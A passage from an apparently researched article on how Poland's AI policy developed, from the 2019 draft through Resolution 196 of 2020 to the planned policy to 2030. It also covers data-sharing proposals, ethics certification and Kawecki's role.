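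But the reform was much narrower than the proposals in *AlgoPolska*. It mostly gave individuals rights against a particular bank or insurer after a decision. The paper called for the public, companies, researchers and officials to work out the rules together, and for the law to name areas where only humans may decide. It especially emphasized transparency in public administration, but the tax provision in the 2019 act extended automated processing without a new right to an explanation.

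This comparison of a law with a set of proposals does not show whether Kawecki agreed with *AlgoPolska*. The ministry had some contact with the project. Mileszyk and colleagues thanked eight people for taking part in a seminar on the report, including Szymielewicz of Panoptykon and Anna Podgórska-Buompane, one of the ministry's experts in the 2018 education group. Kawecki was not among the eight.

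## From the draft assumptions to the 2020 policy

The government took two more years to turn the draft assumptions into a policy. A team from several ministries wrote a new draft in 2019, and Kawecki left the administration shortly before it came out.

### The memorandum and the drafting team

On 26 February 2019, five days after parliament passed the GDPR implementing act, four ministers signed a memorandum on developing AI in Poland. They were the ministers for digital affairs, for enterprise and technology, for science and higher education, and for investment and development. The memorandum set up an interministerial team to write the policy.

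The team's work appeared on 20 August as *Polityka Rozwoju Sztucznej Inteligencji w Polsce na lata 2019–2027* (Ciesielski, Flakiewicz et al., 2019). The credits, which do not include Kawecki, list twelve members and two leaders: Jan Filip Staniłko, who directed the enterprise ministry's Innovation Department, and Robert Kroplewski, the digital minister's plenipotentiary. Six of the twelve had been the digital ministry's experts in the 2018 working groups, assuming that Anna Podgórska is the Anna Podgórska-Buompane of the education group.

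Ciesielski and colleagues thanked the working groups and adopted much of Group 2's ambition. They wanted Poland to join the 20–25% of countries that build AI and to have more than 700 firms doing so by 2025. Group 2 had wanted total Polish revenue from building AI to grow at least 24-fold, but the 2019 draft applied the figure to the firms themselves, which were to grow almost 25 times larger to become productive.

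Group 2 had proposed six "ecosystems", each with its own leader, and a new government centre for AI. Ciesielski and colleagues instead put an existing body in charge, the Committee of the Council of Ministers for Digitisation, which the digital minister chaired.

### Kawecki's resignation

Kawecki was a director at the ministry for about the first five months of the team's work. He then resigned and became dean at the WSB university in Warsaw (Wyższa Szkoła Bankowa, the Higher Banking School) on 1 August 2019, less than three weeks before the date on the draft. The insurance site beinsured.pl reported on 6 August that he had said he was available to the minister as an expert.

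The article did not report whether the minister took up the offer, or which subjects Kawecki had in mind. The GDPR is the most likely, since the article deals mainly with his work on data protection. The 2019 draft acknowledges groups of experts and conference participants collectively, so an occasional adviser would not be named. He may also have advised on later versions, but the offer alone is not evidence that he did.

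### Data access in the 2019 draft

Group 1 had wanted the state to help companies pay for AI on condition that they put their own data into public data stores. Ciesielski and colleagues kept this condition, so a company would have to share the data it generated if it wanted to take part in a publicly supported AI project. They also started, as Group 1 had, with the public institutions that already sold data, and kept its proposal that publicly funded researchers share anonymised data.

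They also proposed a voluntary scheme, "virtual data repositories", in which companies would share raw data with each other for mutual benefit. A company could therefore avoid sharing data unless it wanted public money for AI.

The repositories are also the closest thing in the draft to Group 2's National Data Integration Node. The draft keeps the common interface for developers but drops the central node. Instead, data holders would form a federation and connect their scattered collections through a shared standard. NASK, the state research institute, would supply the standard through a new cybersecurity centre for AI and manage the rules of access, but would not act as an intermediary for the data. The main chapter on data has no equivalent of Group 2's three levels of access.

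Ciesielski and colleagues distinguished the repositories from a "data trust", in which an intermediary stands between the holders and users of data. They were interested in data trusts but saw many obstacles. Polish firms often lacked the skills to set a data policy, and there were few contracts anywhere that they could copy. The only model the team named was that of Element AI, a Canadian company.

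In another version of Group 2's proposal for a chief data officer, the committee on digitisation would coordinate data policy, and the policy could name national stewards for public data or for particular sectors. The digital minister would map the country's data, because nobody could yet estimate how much the Polish economy held. One way to find out was to make officials state, in the impact assessment for every new regulation, what data the regulation would require and where that data would come from.

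This is similar to the Data Management Department's work on the state's own databases, but the chapter does not mention the department. Its staff might well have done the mapping, since their minister was responsible for it, but the team did not specify who would.

The team proposed less on personal data, Kawecki's main field. Ciesielski and colleagues called a policy on access to both personal and non-personal data a top priority, but most of their detailed proposals concern non-personal data from industry. The exception is a bold proposal to treat unprocessed data as a common good, outside intellectual property protection "like mathematical equations". They applied this to data generated by human activity, which often identifies people, in which case the GDPR would still apply even without intellectual property rights.

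The draft is also inconsistent about trade secrets. In one place the team wanted guidelines that would exclude digital data, especially raw data, from trade secrets. In another they exempted legally protected trade secrets from the duty to share data obtained with public funds, so a company could not have told from the draft which data it would have to share.

### Ethics and automated decisions

The virtual chair of AI law and ethics is the clearest link between the ethics plans of 2018 and those of 2019. The 2018 action plan listed it as a single task without details. By August 2019 the ministry had announced its launch, and Ciesielski and colleagues described it as an independent committee attached to the ministry and working under an agreement with Polish universities. It would study the legal and ethical problems of AI, advise the government on new rules and on updates to its ethical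 guidelines, and publish its results.

The ministry had also planned a catalogue of ethical criteria for developers, and the 2019 team wanted to add certification. Since most people cannot judge how an AI system works, an outside organisation could certify that a system was transparent, accountable and impartial. Certificates would be voluntary, and EU countries would recognise each other's. A pilot would come first.

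A certificate gives the public information about a system as a whole before anyone has complained, while the GDPR implementing act helps a person question a particular decision on credit or insurance. A bank could in principle hold a certificate for its software and still owe a refused applicant an explanation. A voluntary scheme would probably attract the more careful developers first, and the team proposed no penalty for those who did not join.

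### The policy the government adopted

The committee on digitisation approved a revised version in September 2020. CMS Law-Now, a law firm's news service, reported that the next committee was due to adopt it around the end of that month. The plan now included a coordination centre at the digital ministry to monitor the policy and bring together AI funding from the state budget, EU programmes and investment funds.

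The government took about three months longer than that. On 28 December 2020 it passed Resolution 196, with the Council of Ministers' *Policy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Poland from 2020* (2020) as an appendix. The text of the resolution, Rada Ministrów's *Uchwała nr 196 Rady Ministrów* (2021), requires the minister responsible for informatisation to carry out the policy and to report to the government by 1 September each year on the previous year's work.

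The policy has short-term goals to 2023, medium-term goals to 2027 and long-term goals for the years after. It sorts them into six areas:

- society, meaning a population that gains from the data economy and keeps learning
- innovative companies, with funding, more orders and looser rules for trials
- science, including AI departments, doctoral training and research grants
- education, from primary school to courses for people who may lose their jobs to automation
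- international cooperation, which covers both the promotion of Polish firms and diplomacy on AI rules
- the public sector, including state orders for AI and access to public data

The 2020 policy does not cover national security or defence, although the Council of Ministers expected civilian and military bodies to cooperate where this was useful for defence.

Some of the working groups' material remained in the 2020 policy. The chart of what AI could add to the Polish economy comes from Group 2's 2018 report. The government put the gain in priority sectors at about 2.65% of GDP. The forecast that 130 new jobs would appear for every 100 old ones is probably the Gartner figure that Group 2 cited, rounded up.

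The government kept the 2019 draft's main instruments for data. In the policy's summary, it promises virtual data repositories or data trusts, and as much open public data as possible for citizens and businesses. It groups repositories and trusts together as a "trusted data space", although the 2019 team had carefully distinguished them. The summary omits the condition that companies share data in return for support, but a summary could easily leave out such a detail, so this is not evidence that the government dropped the idea.

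The policy spreads ethics over several areas. Its summary puts the ethical and safe use of AI under science, and human dignity and fundamental rights under international cooperation. In the introduction, the Council of Ministers wanted Poland to be heard in the global debate on AI ethics, including on algorithms that decide who gets access to public services. The point about algorithms comes closest to the subject of Kawecki's reform. The introduction treats it as a matter for global debate, although Polish borrowers and insurance customers had already had enforceable rights for a year and a half.

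### Kroplewski and "trustworthy AI"

The 2019 draft has "trustworthy AI" in its subtitle. By then the phrase was common in international documents, above all the recommendations on AI adopted on 22 May 2019 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The team listed these recommendations among its sources, along with the ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group.

In *Kodeks etyczny AI*, Kroplewski (2021) wrote that the idea of trust as a basis for international agreement came "also from Poland", from the work of the expert group at the digital ministry and its principle that AI ethics should rest on human dignity.

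Kroplewski was describing work he took part in. He led the ministry's AI team in 2018 and co-led the 2019 draft, and according to his author's note, he initiated and co-wrote the 2020 policy and was an OECD expert. He was therefore in a position to know, but also had a reason to rate the Polish contribution highly. The timing is consistent with his account, since the working groups had finished six months before the OECD acted. But he did not cite a Polish proposal or an OECD record showing that the OECD took the idea from Poland.

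Another part of his chronology is doubtful. He said the OECD recommendations had inspired the Commission's ethics guidelines, among other work, but the Commission's experts published the guidelines in April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its text. Earlier OECD drafts could have influenced them. It is at least as likely, and compatible with his use of "also", that several groups with some of the same members arrived at the phrase together.

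### The planned policy to 2030

The digital ministry is now trying to replace the 2020 policy. It consulted its own AI working group and then the public on a new text in May and June 2025. It received about 1,000 proposed changes from nearly 200 people and organisations, according to Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Ocena skutków regulacji* (2026). On 15 April 2026 it published a formal draft resolution for comment, Rada Ministrów's *w sprawie ustanowienia „Polityki rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 roku”* (2026), which would repeal Resolution 196.

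Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji argued in its justification for the draft (*Uzasadnienie*) that the technology and the rules around it had changed since 2020. The main change in the rules is the EU's 2024 AI Act. The new policy would also include provisions on security and critical infrastructure.

It has far more numerical targets than the summary of the 2020 policy. By 2030, at least 80% of bodies that carry out public tasks should use AI tools, and court proceedings should be at least 30% shorter thanks to AI. Computing power for AI in the national research network should rise from 3 to 40 exaflops. Data is still a concern. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji wants to add data for building AI to the state's open data portal, and wrote that the protection of personal data should be integral to every sector the policy covers.

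Not everyone thought the safeguards were sufficient. Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska (2026), a group that campaigns for open government, had made eleven recommendations on an earlier version, mostly on transparency and oversight of AI in the public sector. On 14 May it complained that the ministry had not adopted them to any significant extent. The Rada Działalności Pożytku Publicznego, a council that advises the government on voluntary organisations, supported the draft but wanted citizens and NGOs to have a bigger role in shaping and monitoring AI policy. Companies in the association AI Chamber asked for a short operational plan that businesses could understand and for a tax break for firms that adopt AI, as Bankier.pl's *Przedsiębiorcy chcą „ulgi na adopcję AI”* (2026) reported on 7 June.

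The policy was still a draft at that point. Two days later the government adopted a related document, Rada Ministrów's *Strategia Cyfryzacji Państwa* (2026), but it is a general strategy for digitising the state and does not replace the AI policy. As of early December 2026, there are no known reports that the government has adopted the policy to 2030, so Resolution 196 is probably still in force.
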